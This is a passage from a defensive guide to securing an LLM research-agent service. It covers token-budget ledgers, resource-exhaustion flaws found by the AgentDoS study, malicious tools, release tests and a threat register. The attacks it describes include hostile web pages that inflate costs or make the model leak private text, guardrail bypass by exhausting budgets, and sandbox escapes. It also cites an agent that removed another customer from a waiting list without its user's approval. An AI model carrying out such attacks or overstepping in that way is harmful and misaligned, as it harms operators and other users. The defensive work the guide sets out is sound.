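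The 76.9% saving on the padded result may not have come entirely from the ledger. The same gateway also limits the size of tool results, and the program shortens the conversation between subtasks. The comparison switched all of these on together, so the size limit alone might have achieved much of the saving. The 5.1% saving on false errors probably understates what the ledger could save in a longer attack, since Fu and colleagues induced up to 100 retries and this test used at most four errors.

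The guarantee holds only if nobody takes over the trusted program or the gateway and the agent has no other way to reach the model. The provider must also enforce the reply limit and report usage correctly, an assumption that hidden reasoning of the kind Khan describes would break. If a call uses more tokens than the gateway reserved, the design stops the task, but the provider has already charged for the extra tokens.

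The trusted program also has to check an independent record, such as an order in a shop's database, to verify that each subtask is complete. A research question has no such record, so the research agent's team can use the ledger but not this check.

### When a budget shuts out honest users

In the first attack in the table, the defence saved tokens but lowered the success rate by 14 percentage points. A hard budget can stop a legitimate task because an attacker's web page used up its allowance, and the attacker may want that result as much as a large bill.

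The recovery pool prevented much of this harm, and tasks used less than 40% of it on average. When Chen and colleagues removed the pool, the success rate across all strengths of attack fell from 58% to 21% for added text, from 64% to 23% for padded results and from 55% to 31% for false errors. A team that adopts only the hard limits from this design could therefore lose many more tasks than in the main results.

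Large reservations can also block users while money is still available. Khan's simplest method of estimating a call's cost set aside four to six times what the call used. Counting tokens with the model's own tokenizer brought the reservation close to the actual cost, but took roughly one to two seconds per call.

If a guardrail uses up its token budget before reaching a decision, the system can either let the action proceed unchecked or refuse it. An attacker who uses up the budget can then bypass the guardrail if the system allows the action, or block legitimate work if the system refuses. Refusing is usually better for actions that could do serious damage, since the user can try again later.

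### The research agent's budget

The team expects an ordinary task to make 10 model calls with the sizes in the first example. At Claude Sonnet 4.6's prices, without a caching discount, each task's input costs 42 cents and its ten 500-token replies cost about 8 cents. With all 50 workers busy, the system would run 750 such tasks an hour, costing about $370.

Tasks with 100 calls would take about 40 minutes each at the same speed, so the service could finish only 75 an hour, at a total cost of about $2,400. The number of workers therefore limits the hourly bill, but long tasks still make it more than six times as high and keep other users waiting.

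The team chooses the following starting limits.

| What the gateway limits | Limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls per task | 20 | Twice the expected number |
| Length of one reply | 4,000 tokens | Enough for a written answer |
| Tool result added to the prompt | 10,000 tokens | The agent can read longer documents in parts |
| Spending per task | $1.80, plus $0.20 for a final answer | 20 calls of the expected size cost about $1.59 |
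| Spending per user each day | $10 | About 20 ordinary tasks |
| Spending by the whole service each day | $500 | About 1,000 ordinary tasks, and the most the team can afford |

The last 20 cents are the research agent's recovery pool. If a task reaches another limit, the worker calls the model once more, without tools, to answer from the sources it already has. The worker will shorten the prompt to 45,000 tokens if necessary, because a prompt of that length and a 4,000-token reply would cost 19.5 cents. The answer will include a notice that the research is incomplete. Each task gets only one such call, even if a worker restarts.

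When a worker takes a job, the gateway will reserve the full $2 from both the user's budget and the service's budget, and return what the job doesn't spend. The worker may start the job only if both reservations succeed, so a user with $1.50 left can't start a task that would probably cost 50 cents. The team accepts this at first and will reduce the reservation if measurements show that most tasks stay far below the limit.

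The daily limit for the whole service is the easiest one for an attacker to use to block honest users, because fifty accounts spending $10 each would exhaust it. The team will give new accounts a shared allowance of $100 a day, so that a wave of sign-ups can't spend the money kept for established users. Honest demand could also exhaust the budget, since the service would spend $500 in about 80 minutes at full capacity. The team expects a few hundred questions a day at launch. If demand grows, it can raise the limit or try a cheaper model. The team will also set a slightly higher spending limit with the provider, in case its own ledger has a fault.

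The worker will stop a task after three identical tool calls with identical results and then use the final-answer call. Tools that depend on slow work will wait for it to finish, so the model doesn't have to check repeatedly. The team has no guardrail model. If it adds one, the guardrail's calls will count towards the same task budget, and the worker will refuse any action that the guardrail hasn't approved in time.

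The team can test these rules with prepared replies instead of a live model. One test will return the same error until the worker stops, and another will return a document far above the size limit. A third will have two workers try to reserve the last $2 of a user's budget at the same moment, and only one may succeed. A fourth will shut down the gateway after it sends a call but before it records the cost. When the gateway restarts, the reservation must still be there, and if the provider's records don't show the actual cost, the gateway must charge the maximum. The last test will run a legitimate task that needs 25 calls, and it passes only if the user receives an answer marked as incomplete instead of an error.

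## Count the memory, disk and workers a request can hold

A job uses no tokens while it waits for a slow website, so the gateway's spending limits won't stop it. It still occupies one of the research agent's 50 workers and keeps whatever memory and disk space it has taken. Suppose 25 established users each keep two jobs running all day, and each job lasts an hour and spends 10 cents on model calls. They would occupy every worker all day for $120, well within the service's daily limit of $500.

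The team therefore needs separate limits for workers, memory and disk. Chen and colleagues also enforce time limits separately from their token ledger.

### How long an agent keeps what it uses

*Autonomy Comes with Costs* (Luo, Dai et al.) examines when agents release the memory and disk space they use. It divides these resources into three groups, because an attacker needs a different pattern of requests to exhaust each one.

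An agent releases short-lived resources at the end of each turn, so an attacker has to exhaust them with one demanding request. In one popular agent, a tool fetched every address in a list and held all the replies in memory until it finished. The tool didn't check for duplicates, so one request could make it load the same large file repeatedly until memory ran out.

Long-lived resources last until the chat session ends. Another agent added every question, reply and tool result to a history in memory. By default it sent none of that history back to the model, so the model's limit on prompt length didn't stop the history from growing. An attacker could fill the memory by sending many ordinary requests in one session.

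Full-lifecycle resources are those the agent never releases. For example, one agent downloaded papers for literature reviews and never deleted the files from disk. It limited the number of turns in a session, but an attacker could continue by opening a new session.

A per-request limit protects only short-lived resources. Someone who stays below it can still fill memory during a long session, or the disk over many sessions. Per-session limits have the same weakness if files remain after the session ends.

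### What the AgentDoS study found

Luo and colleagues presented their study and its testing program, AgentDoS, at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They tested 20 open-source agents that offer a web service, and 17 of them had more than 10,000 GitHub stars each.

AgentDoS first searched each agent's source code for operations that store data in memory or write it to disk, then worked out the lifetime of that data. If a function kept data only in its own variable, Python frees the memory when the function ends. If the data stayed in a global variable, AgentDoS checked whether deleting the session replaced that variable. For files, it looked for a deletion later in the task and then in the code that ends a session. The researchers ran the agent to settle unclear cases. When they checked a sample, 95.2% of the lifetimes were correct.

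This search found 2,025 operations that an attacker might be able to misuse. A model wrote requests to reach each operation and revised them according to how much memory or disk the agent used. AgentDoS sent these requests within one session to test long-lived resources and in new sessions to test the others. It reported a denial of service only if the agent stopped responding.

The researchers found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of the 20 agents. Fifteen of the flaws had CVE numbers when the paper came out, all in AutoGPT, SuperAGI and AgentScope.

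| When the agent releases the resource | What exhausts it | What the team has to limit | Flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one turn | One very demanding request | Each request | 17 |
| When the session ends | Many requests in one session | Each session | 5 |
| Never | Requests spread over any number of sessions | Each user and the whole service, with regular deletion | 14 |

A limit on each request would therefore leave 19 of the 36 flaws open. In less than 9% of the 2,025 operations, the agent never released the data, but these operations accounted for 14 of the flaws, all of which filled the disk.

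Luo and colleagues identify two root causes. Developers can't predict which files or results an agent will need later, so they tend to keep nearly everything. They also set incomplete size limits, such as a cap on each download but not on the total. In the five best-known agents, tools such as downloaders accounted for 38% of the operations whose data the agent never released. The other 62% were for the developers' use, mostly logging, so a team that deletes downloads but keeps every log can still run out of space.

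AgentDoS needs the agent's source code and tests only memory and disk, not workers or processor time. If a project didn't state its minimum hardware, the researchers gave it 4 GB of memory and 10 GB of disk. A larger machine would take longer to fail.

AgentDoS may also miss more flaws than its reported detection rate of 94.7% implies. That rate is based on its finding 36 of 38 known flaws, and the researchers found the other two by inspecting only 103 of the roughly 2,000 operations that AgentDoS had not reported. If the rest contain flaws at the same rate, AgentDoS missed about 40. Two cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but a report of no flaws from AgentDoS is still weak evidence that a system has none.

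One of the missed flaws was a path traversal in SuperAGI. SuperAGI deleted its working folder after each chat, but the flaw let a download be saved outside that folder, so the file stayed on disk.

### Filling the disk

According to Luo and colleagues, a 30-second timeout limited each download in the literature-review agent to about 300 MB. About 1,700 downloads of that size would fill the research agent's 500 GB disk if nothing deleted them. Fifty workers that each finished one download every 30 seconds would fill the disk in about 17 minutes. With a one-gigabit-per-second connection, they would take a little over an hour.

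A timeout does not reliably limit the size of a download. The 300 MB figure assumes a speed of 10 MB per second, and at 100 MB per second the same 30-second timeout would allow 3 GB. The study's simplified code uses Python's Requests library, whose timeout applies to each wait for data rather than the whole download, so a server that keeps sending data could continue past 30 seconds. The download tool should count the bytes as they arrive and stop at a fixed limit, because the size a server reports may be false. It should also write the data to disk as it arrives, because holding fifty 300 MB downloads in memory would take 15 GB.

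The disk can fill without an attack. If the service answers 300 questions a day and each leaves 30 MB of papers behind, the disk will be full in about eight weeks.

An attacker may also fill the disk almost completely. The next honest user's job then fails and appears to have caused the problem, as Luo and colleagues point out. To find the real cause, the operator needs a record of how much space each user occupies.

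AutoGPT's maintainers responded to the study by limiting each download to 100 MB and each task's folder to 1 GB, and by deleting the folder when the task ends. These changes cover both root causes, but they don't limit the memory a program uses to read a file. The researchers' test files included web pages of about 100 MB with extremely deep nesting, which can make a parser use too much memory.

Agents also use storage on other machines. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up OpenClaw agents with email accounts and 20 GB disks, and invited twenty researchers to probe them for two weeks. One researcher, who didn't own the agents, asked two of them to remember every conversation. Each agent created a file that grew with every exchange. She then sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 MB each, until the owner confirmed a denial of service on the email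 server. The agents had not told the owner about their growing storage use.

The attachments came to little more than 100 MB, a tiny part of a 20 GB disk, so they probably reached the mail account's limit rather than the disk's. Shapira and colleagues didn't test how large the memory files could become. The case is still a good reason to count storage outside the agent's machine. For the research agent, that storage is the session store, which the team has already decided to put on a separate machine.

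### Occupying the workers

Little's law, a result from queueing theory, gives the number of workers that a stream of jobs will occupy:

L = λ × W

L is the average number of jobs in progress, λ (lambda) is the average number that start per minute, and W is the average time each job takes. The law holds for long-run averages in a stable system, no matter how irregularly jobs arrive.

With 50 workers and 4-minute tasks, λ is 50 ÷ 4, or 12.5 tasks a minute. If every task lasts an hour, 50 requests an hour occupy all the workers. That is less than one request a minute, so a limit of one per minute wouldn't keep the workers from filling up. At 25 hour-long requests an hour, half the workers would be occupied, and the rest could handle only 6.25 4-minute tasks a minute.

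A malicious tool can stretch a task this way, just as a slow website can. In *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) had coding models write tools that took over the processor or graphics processor, or that delayed their replies. The researchers also hid malicious functions inside thousands of real tools. When they ran 130 of the altered tools by hand, every one still did its advertised job. Because they made these tools in a laboratory, the results don't show how common such tools are on public marketplaces.

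Scanning code before installation gives limited protection. Hu and colleagues tested six scanners and counted a tool as malicious if any of them flagged it. Among the altered tools, this missed about 5% of those that took over the processor, 6% of those that delayed their replies and 22% of those that took over the graphics processor. It also flagged between 51% and 82% of harmless code repositories, depending on the category, so a team would still have to review most tools by hand. Time and processor limits work without anyone deciding whether a tool is malicious.

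Overload can also slow an agent without stopping it. In the traffic-replay test by Zambare and colleagues, the agent's dashboard normally updated every 7 to 8 seconds, but at 10,000 packets a second the interval grew to more than 13 seconds. The paper also says the delay grew "about 13 times", which doesn't fit those figures. The test used one prototype on one machine, so it is weak evidence of how much other agents would slow down.

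Their other test is more relevant to saved sessions. They added 20 false attack records to the agent's history, which made the agent record network traffic for longer. This produced much larger files and used more memory and processor time. The research agent should therefore never take its limits from a saved session.

### Honest tasks are hard to predict

Strict limits are hard to set because ordinary tasks use very different amounts of resources. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found large differences across 144 coding tasks. The agent program used about 185 MB of memory when idle, but its tools could raise the total to 2–4 GB for a second or two. In the most extreme task, memory averaged 264 MB but peaked at 4,060 MB.

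These bursts make it hard to choose one memory limit for a whole agent. If the limit is near the average, the operating system may kill the agent during a burst, and the agent loses its conversation with the model. If the limit is near the peak, a machine with 128 GB can run only 32 to 64 agents, and most of the memory is unused. Zheng and colleagues propose a separate limit for each tool call.

Running times vary too. When the researchers ran one task three times, it took 402, 222 and 259 seconds. Most tasks also included at least three consecutive runs of the same test command, so a loop detector that checked only for repeated commands would stop a lot of legitimate work. The research agent's rule is safer because it also requires identical results. Coding agents run more tests than a research agent would, so these figures are only a guide until the team measures its own tasks.

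### The research agent's limits

The team plans to rent a machine with 128 GB of memory and chooses these starting values.

| Control | Starting value | How it can harm an honest long task |
|---|---|---|
| Early refusal | No request over 100 KB, and none from a user who has no quota left | A user can't paste in a long report |
| Bounded queue | 125 waiting jobs, at most 5 per user | A user with 20 related questions has to send them in batches |
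| Running jobs | 2 per user, and 10 for all new accounts together | Two long jobs keep the same user's short question waiting |
| Worker time | 2 hours per user each day | Eight jobs of the maximum length use up the day's allowance |
| Deadlines | 15 minutes per job, 5 per program and 2 per download | A slow archive or large calculation may never finish |
| Disk quotas per user | 100 MB per file, 2 GB per job and 500 MB of saved sessions | A large dataset doesn't fit |
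| Total disk quotas | 100 GB for running jobs and 200 GB for saved sessions | A user below the personal quota can't save if others have filled the store |
| Deletion and expiry | Job files when the job ends, sessions after 90 days without use, logs after 30 days | A resumed task has to download its sources again, and a long break may lose the session |
| Operating-system limits | 2 GB of memory and one processor core per microVM | A program that loads a large table fails |

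The HTTP server will check a request's size before anything else reads it. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of a 100 MB text file that an attacker presents as background material. It recommends watching for high processor use while software converts the text into tokens, before the model runs. The research agent's gateway must count a request's tokens to reserve money, so a huge request could use up processor time even if the gateway then refused it.

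By Little's law, if workers finish 12.5 tasks a minute, the last of 125 waiting jobs will start after about 10 minutes. If every job ran until its deadline, the wait would be about 38 minutes. When the queue is full, the server will refuse new jobs and tell users to try later. Workers will take jobs from different users in turn, so a user who submits five questions can't delay other users' first questions.

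The 15-minute deadline is nearly four times as long as the average task takes. At the usual speed, 20 model calls take 8 minutes, which leaves 7 minutes for slow tools. An attacker would now need to submit 200 jobs an hour, instead of 50, to occupy all the workers. The daily allowance of worker time limits repeated attempts, so the 25 users in the opening example could hold every worker for one hour a day instead of all day.

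To reduce the harm to long research tasks, the worker will stop after 14 minutes, use the final-answer call that the token budget already reserves, and save the session. The user can then resume the work as a new job, and other users get a turn in between. A single calculation that needs more than five minutes will still fail, because the worker destroys the microVM and the unfinished result. If enough users need such calculations, the team could reserve five workers for jobs of up to an hour. By Little's law, those workers could handle five hour-long jobs an hour, and if attackers filled them, the other 45 workers would still be free.

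Each job may run only one microVM at a time. Fifty microVMs with 2 GB each need 100 GB of memory, and fifty workers need about 9 GB more if they resemble the agents that Zheng and colleagues measured. That leaves about 19 GB for the operating system, the download containers and the tool servers. If a program exceeds its 2 GB, only that program fails. The worker keeps the conversation, so the model can try again with less data.

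The disk quotas allow 2 GB for each of the 50 running jobs, compared with 10 GB in the team's first estimate. Each job's files will go on a separate volume of fixed size, so the operating system will enforce the limit even if the download tool miscounts. A crashed worker can't delete its volume, so a separate program will check every ten minutes and delete any volume that has no running job.

Expiry needs more care because it destroys something a user chose to save. The service will warn the user two weeks before it deletes a session and let them download a copy. If the session store fills up, the service will stop saving new sessions instead of deleting old ones early. Early deletion would let an attacker erase other people's work by saving a lot of data.

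The tests must cover all three lifetimes. AgentFuzz, an earlier testing tool, found only 3 of the 38 known flaws in the AgentDoS study, and Luo and colleagues attribute five of its misses to sending every request in a new session. The team will run one oversized download, then many small downloads in one session, then the same number spread across many sessions. It will also run a tool that never replies and stop a worker halfway through a job. After each test, the team will wait for the cleaning program to finish, then measure memory and disk use. Both must return to their starting levels, apart from the logs and saved sessions that the service is meant to keep.

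## Rank the risks and set conditions for opening the service

The research agent's team now has a long list of planned controls and a test for most of them. It can't build everything at once, and some controls will probably fail their first test. The team has to decide which failures would keep the service closed and which it could fix after opening. It can't base these decisions on past incidents, as it could with a running service, because this one has had no users and no attacks.

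### What a CVSS score leaves out

CVSS scores the severity of a known flaw. The version 3.1 base score depends on how an attacker reaches the flaw, how difficult the attack is, whether it needs an account or an action by a user, how far the damage spreads, and how much confidentiality, integrity and availability the victim loses. The score does not estimate how likely an attack is. An unbuilt design has no known flaws, so the team would have to invent one to score, and the result would mostly reflect the team's guesses.

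The score also leaves out reversibility and money. A flaw that let any logged-in user read everyone's saved research would score 6.5. So would a flaw that let the same user take the whole service down, although the team can restart a service and can't take back copied research. A flaw that let a user run up a huge bill would score 0 if the service kept running and no data leaked or changed.

Flaws with equal scores can also pose different risks to a given design. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* lists a score of 8.8 for two OpenClaw flaws. One let an attacker take over an agent after its user clicked a link, and the other let code escape from a Docker sandbox. The research agent's team should worry more about sandbox escapes, because it plans to run strangers' code in sandboxes all day.

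CVSS will become more useful once the team has chosen its libraries. Advisories for those libraries usually include a score, which helps the team decide which advisories to read first.

### Four questions a design can answer

The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommends classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Likelihood is difficult to judge without a record of attacks, but the team can tell from the design who can reach a weak point and roughly what resources an attack would take. Impact depends largely on the authority of the component under attack. The team therefore asks four questions about each threat.

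- Reach: who can send input to the weak point? The author of a web page counts as a stranger even if the service requires a login.
- Authority: which files, keys and other people's data can the component use?
- Cost to the attacker: how many accounts, requests, hours or dollars would the attack take? The team can often work this out from its own limits.
- Reversibility: can the operator restore what was there before, and how quickly?

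An agent can cause irreversible harm without an attacker. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an AI agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to complete its user's task. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not reverse it.

Multiplying ratings into one score, as Bilrost does with likelihood and impact, can rank a frequent nuisance equal to a rare disaster. The research agent's team instead sorts threats into two groups. If a user or a web page could cause harm that the team can neither undo nor afford, the control for that threat must pass its test before anyone outside the team uses the service. Controls for other threats can wait until sign-up opens to strangers. Within each group, the team ranks threats by authority and the resources an attacker needs.

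This rule may delay a feature because of an attack that never comes. The team can reduce the delay by opening without that feature.

### How soon attacks follow an advisory

LangFlow lets users publish workflows that anyone can run without logging in. On 17 March 2026, an advisory disclosed that a visitor could supply code for such a workflow and the server would run it without a sandbox. Within hours, the security company Sysdig set up vulnerable LangFlow servers as honeypots. According to Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), the first attack on them came just under 20 hours after the advisory. About five hours after that attack, an attacker collected a server's environment variables.

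Sysdig found no public exploit code at the time of the first attack and concluded that attackers had worked from the advisory. It recorded attacks from six internet addresses in 48 hours, but four of these probably belonged to one operator and the other two shared a server, so there may have been only two attackers. Honeypots can't show how many real users lost data, and somebody may have attacked a real server before Sysdig's honeypots were ready. Sysdig sells software that detects such attacks, but its timeline is detailed enough to be useful.

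Sysdig suggests that attackers targeted the flaw because exploiting it took only one request and no login, LangFlow was widely installed, and its servers usually held valuable keys. These reasons are close to the team's questions about reach, effort and authority, although Sysdig inferred them without hearing from the attackers.

Operators usually take much longer to install a fix. Sysdig gives a median of about 20 days but doesn't name a source. Techzine reported that most of the OpenClaw installations found in SecurityScorecard's scan were still running older versions when the scan became public, 11 days after the January fixes. One scan can't show how long each installation stayed on an older version.

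*Ollama in the Wild* (2026) covers servers that run models, not agents, over a full year. The most common version over the year was a 2024 release, which was still among the top three in the final five months. About 26% of the internet addresses appeared on only one day, so the researchers could not follow every installation for long. Roughly 775 addresses appeared and 761 disappeared each day, yet old versions remained common, so new servers may be starting out with old software. If so, a team that distributes an agent can't rely on a later update to correct an unsafe default.

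The research agent's team will run the only copy of its service, so it can install a fix as soon as it has one, but somebody has to notice the advisory first. GitHub published the LangFlow advisory at 20:05 London time, and the first recorded attack came at 16:04 the next day. A London team that checked for advisories at 9:00 that morning would have had about seven hours to respond.

### Conditions that can fail

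A release condition needs a test with a definite result. "The service limits requests" is too vague, because a limit of a million requests a minute would satisfy it. The team writes eight tests and decides when each must pass.

| Test | What the team does | Result needed to pass | Needed before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port scan of the default installation | Installs the release on a clean machine from its own instructions and scans every port from outside | Only the gateway's encrypted web port answers | Invited users |
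| Unauthenticated calls to every route | Calls each route without a login, then requests one user's jobs and sessions with another user's login | Only the health check answers the first calls, and the second calls reveal and change nothing | Invited users |
| Settings from an untrusted user | Sends launch commands, unexpected fields and old session files to every route that accepts data | No program starts unless it is on the approved list, and the store rejects the old files | Invited users |
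| Containment | Runs the harmless test program inside a microVM | It can't reach the host, the network or another job, and it stops when the worker destroys the microVM | Invited users |
| Budget overrun | Sets the service's daily limit to $20 and submits 50 expensive jobs at once | No more than 10 run at a time, and a simulated provider's bill stays within $20 | Invited users |
| Shutdown drill | Asks someone who didn't write the service to close it from written instructions | Within 15 minutes, the service refuses requests, no job is running and the provider rejects the old key | Invited users |
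| Session flood | Has 50 new test accounts submit jobs as fast as they can for an hour | An established user's question starts within 10 minutes, and memory and disk use later return to normal | Public sign-up |
| Stalled tool | Replaces a tool server with one that never replies | The worker is free within 15 minutes, and the user receives an answer marked as incomplete | Public sign-up |

The team first works through the session flood on paper and finds a mistake in the limits it set. New accounts can occupy only 10 workers, but 25 new accounts with five waiting jobs each would fill all 125 places in the queue. The server would then refuse established users even though 40 workers were free. The team reserves 100 of the places for established users. It will also run AgentDoS in the real test.

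During the shutdown drill, the team will check the machine's list of running processes instead of asking the agent whether it has stopped. The team will also practise restoring the previous version, because a fix may be faulty.

The joint guidance, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, sets several comparable conditions. It tells organisations to model threats while planning a deployment, test their procedures for responding to a compromised agent, and interrupt long-running tasks. Its prerequisites include a sandboxed environment, rate limiting and credentials that expire when a job ends. It also refers buyers to CISA's 2025 minimum elements for a software bill of materials, a formal version of the library list the team will check against advisories. The guidance gives no numerical thresholds, so each team must set its own.

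The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also suggest using a second agent to check new tasks against policy. The second agent's calls would count towards the task's token budget, like those of any other guardrail. The agencies' strictest condition is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The research agent can warn users not to submit confidential material, but it can't make them comply.

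### How far a code scanner helps

Scanning source code takes less work than attacking a running service. Zhang and colleagues finished their ClawAudit rules, then tested them on 217 OpenClaw advisories published later. The rules raised detection from 21.7% to 66.8% in Semgrep, which looks for patterns in code, and from 13.8% to 75.1% in CodeQL, which can also take account of some calls to other functions. Detection rates were within 4 percentage points of these results on the older advisories from which the researchers had derived the rules, so the rules were not simply fitted to old flaws.

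The counting method probably makes the rates look better than they would be in use. For each advisory, the researchers scanned only the files that the fix later changed. They counted the flaw as detected if the scanner reported anything in any of those files other than test files, so a warning about a harmless line counted if it was in the right file.

The researchers had good reason to match whole files, because fixes often move code and requiring a warning on the exact line would have missed some correct detections. This method can still miss a detection if the cause of a flaw lies in a file that the fix didn't change. Rules that produce many warnings are also more likely to flag the right file by chance, and the study included no comparable files without known flaws to show how often that happens.

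The results on OpenClaw's complete code from June 2026 were much weaker. Semgrep with the new rules reported 3,473 findings, and CodeQL reported 3,756. One reviewer examined 25 from each and judged 6 of the 50 to be real, three from each tool. A finding counted as real if the code matched the problem described by the rule, whether or not anyone had exploited it. The researchers spread the sample across different rules, and none of the sampled findings from the rules with the most findings were real, so the share of real findings overall could be lower than 12%. At five minutes each, reviewing the Semgrep findings alone would take about 290 hours.

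If the team blocked every release until it had cleared thousands of warnings like these, developers would soon learn to ignore them. All six real findings came from narrow rules, such as one for login checks that allow access by default and one for sandboxes that are off by default. The team can write similar rules for Python and let those block a release, and give the broader warnings to a reviewer as places to look.

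A scan can also fail to finish. On OpenClaw's code, 21 of CodeQL's 104 standard security queries, including the one for command injection, each failed to finish within four hours. The team's build must treat an unfinished query as a failed test.

Semgrep with the new rules detected five of the 10 missing authorization checks in one class, and CodeQL detected four. The team will get better evidence about its saved sessions than either tool can provide by trying to open one with another user's login.

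### Open in stages

The joint guidance recommends deploying an agent in phases, giving it more access and autonomy in each phase, and using evaluations to decide when to expand or roll back. The research agent's team plans four stages.

| Stage | Who can use it | Limits | What must happen before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal | The team, with test accounts | Private address and simulated model provider | The six tests for invited users pass |
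| Invitation | 20 people the team knows | 5 workers, $50 a day, no code-running tool | Two weeks pass without an unexplained tool call or charge, and the last two tests pass |
| Approved sign-up | Up to 200 people the team approves | 20 workers, $200 a day, calculations allowed | A month passes without a serious incident, and an outside tester finds no way into another user's data |
| Open sign-up | Anyone | 50 workers, $500 a day | None; regular tests continue |

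An invitation stage without incidents is only limited evidence that the service is safe. $50 a day pays for 100 ordinary tasks at about 50 cents each, or 1,400 tasks in two weeks. If none of n independent tasks fails, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is approximately 3/n, or about 0.2% here. At the full rate of 750 tasks an hour, the service could still have between one and two failures an hour. The invited users also have no reason to attack the service, so this stage provides little evidence about how it handles hostile requests. Strangers' access therefore depends on the flood test and the outside tester as well as on time without an incident.

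The team will return to the previous stage if it finds an unexplained tool call, a charge missing from the ledger, or one user's data in another user's session. It will close the service completely if it can't tell which users or keys are affected.

After opening, the team's scope triggers still apply, and several other events will reopen the threat model:

- the team adds a tool or tool server, changes the model, or raises a limit
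- the provider changes its prices or the way it counts tokens
- a release test that used to pass begins to fail
- an incident or a near miss contradicts one of the model's assumptions
- an advisory describes a flaw that a request or downloaded file could reach

A security advisory needs the fastest response. Every hour, an automated check will compare the list of components with new advisories and notify whoever is on call of any match. That person will have four hours to install a fix, show that the flaw doesn't affect the service, or switch off the vulnerable feature. If nobody responds in that time, the gateway will stop accepting new jobs. A false alarm could therefore close the service overnight, but the team accepts this risk while the service has only a few hundred users.

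### The research agent's register

The team ranks its six main threats in the order below. The costs assume that the planned limits work.

| Threat | Reach | Authority at stake | Cost to the attacker | Can the team undo the harm? | Release condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user changes which program the service starts | Any account holder | The service's own account | One request, if a check is missing | No, because the program may copy data out | Untrusted settings test |
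| A user opens another user's session | Any account holder | That user's research | One request, if a check is missing | No | Calls with another user's login |
| A web page makes the model send private text to the page's owner | Author of any page the agent reads | The text of one job | One web page, though it may not work every time | No | None; recorded exception |
| A program escapes from its microVM | Author of such a page, or a user who requests calculations | Every job on the machine | A flaw in Firecracker or the host's kernel that the team hasn't fixed | No | Containment test |
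| Expensive tasks use up the budget | Any account holder or page author | The provider's key, through the gateway | 50 established accounts to spend a full day's $500 | No, but the team can afford the daily limit | Budget overrun test |
| Jobs fill the workers, queue or disk | Any account holder | The service's capacity | Five free accounts to shut out other newcomers | Yes, by blocking the accounts and clearing their jobs | Session flood and stalled tool tests |

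An escape from a microVM would do more damage than the theft of one session, but it ranks lower because the attacker needs a flaw in mature software. One forgotten check in the team's new code could expose a session. The order can change within a day. If an advisory describes a way out of Firecracker, an escape becomes much easier and moves to the top of the register until the team has installed the fix.

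Under the team's own rule, the risk of leaking text through a web address should keep the service closed, because any web page might cause the leak and nobody can retrieve the leaked text. The team has no reliable test for the leak and doesn't want to stop the agent from following links. The release maintainer therefore signs an exception for the invitation stage, provided that users see a warning before they submit each question. At every later stage, the maintainer must renew the exception or restrict links to addresses from the user and search results. The exception ends immediately if the service starts accepting uploaded files or connecting to anyone's private documents.
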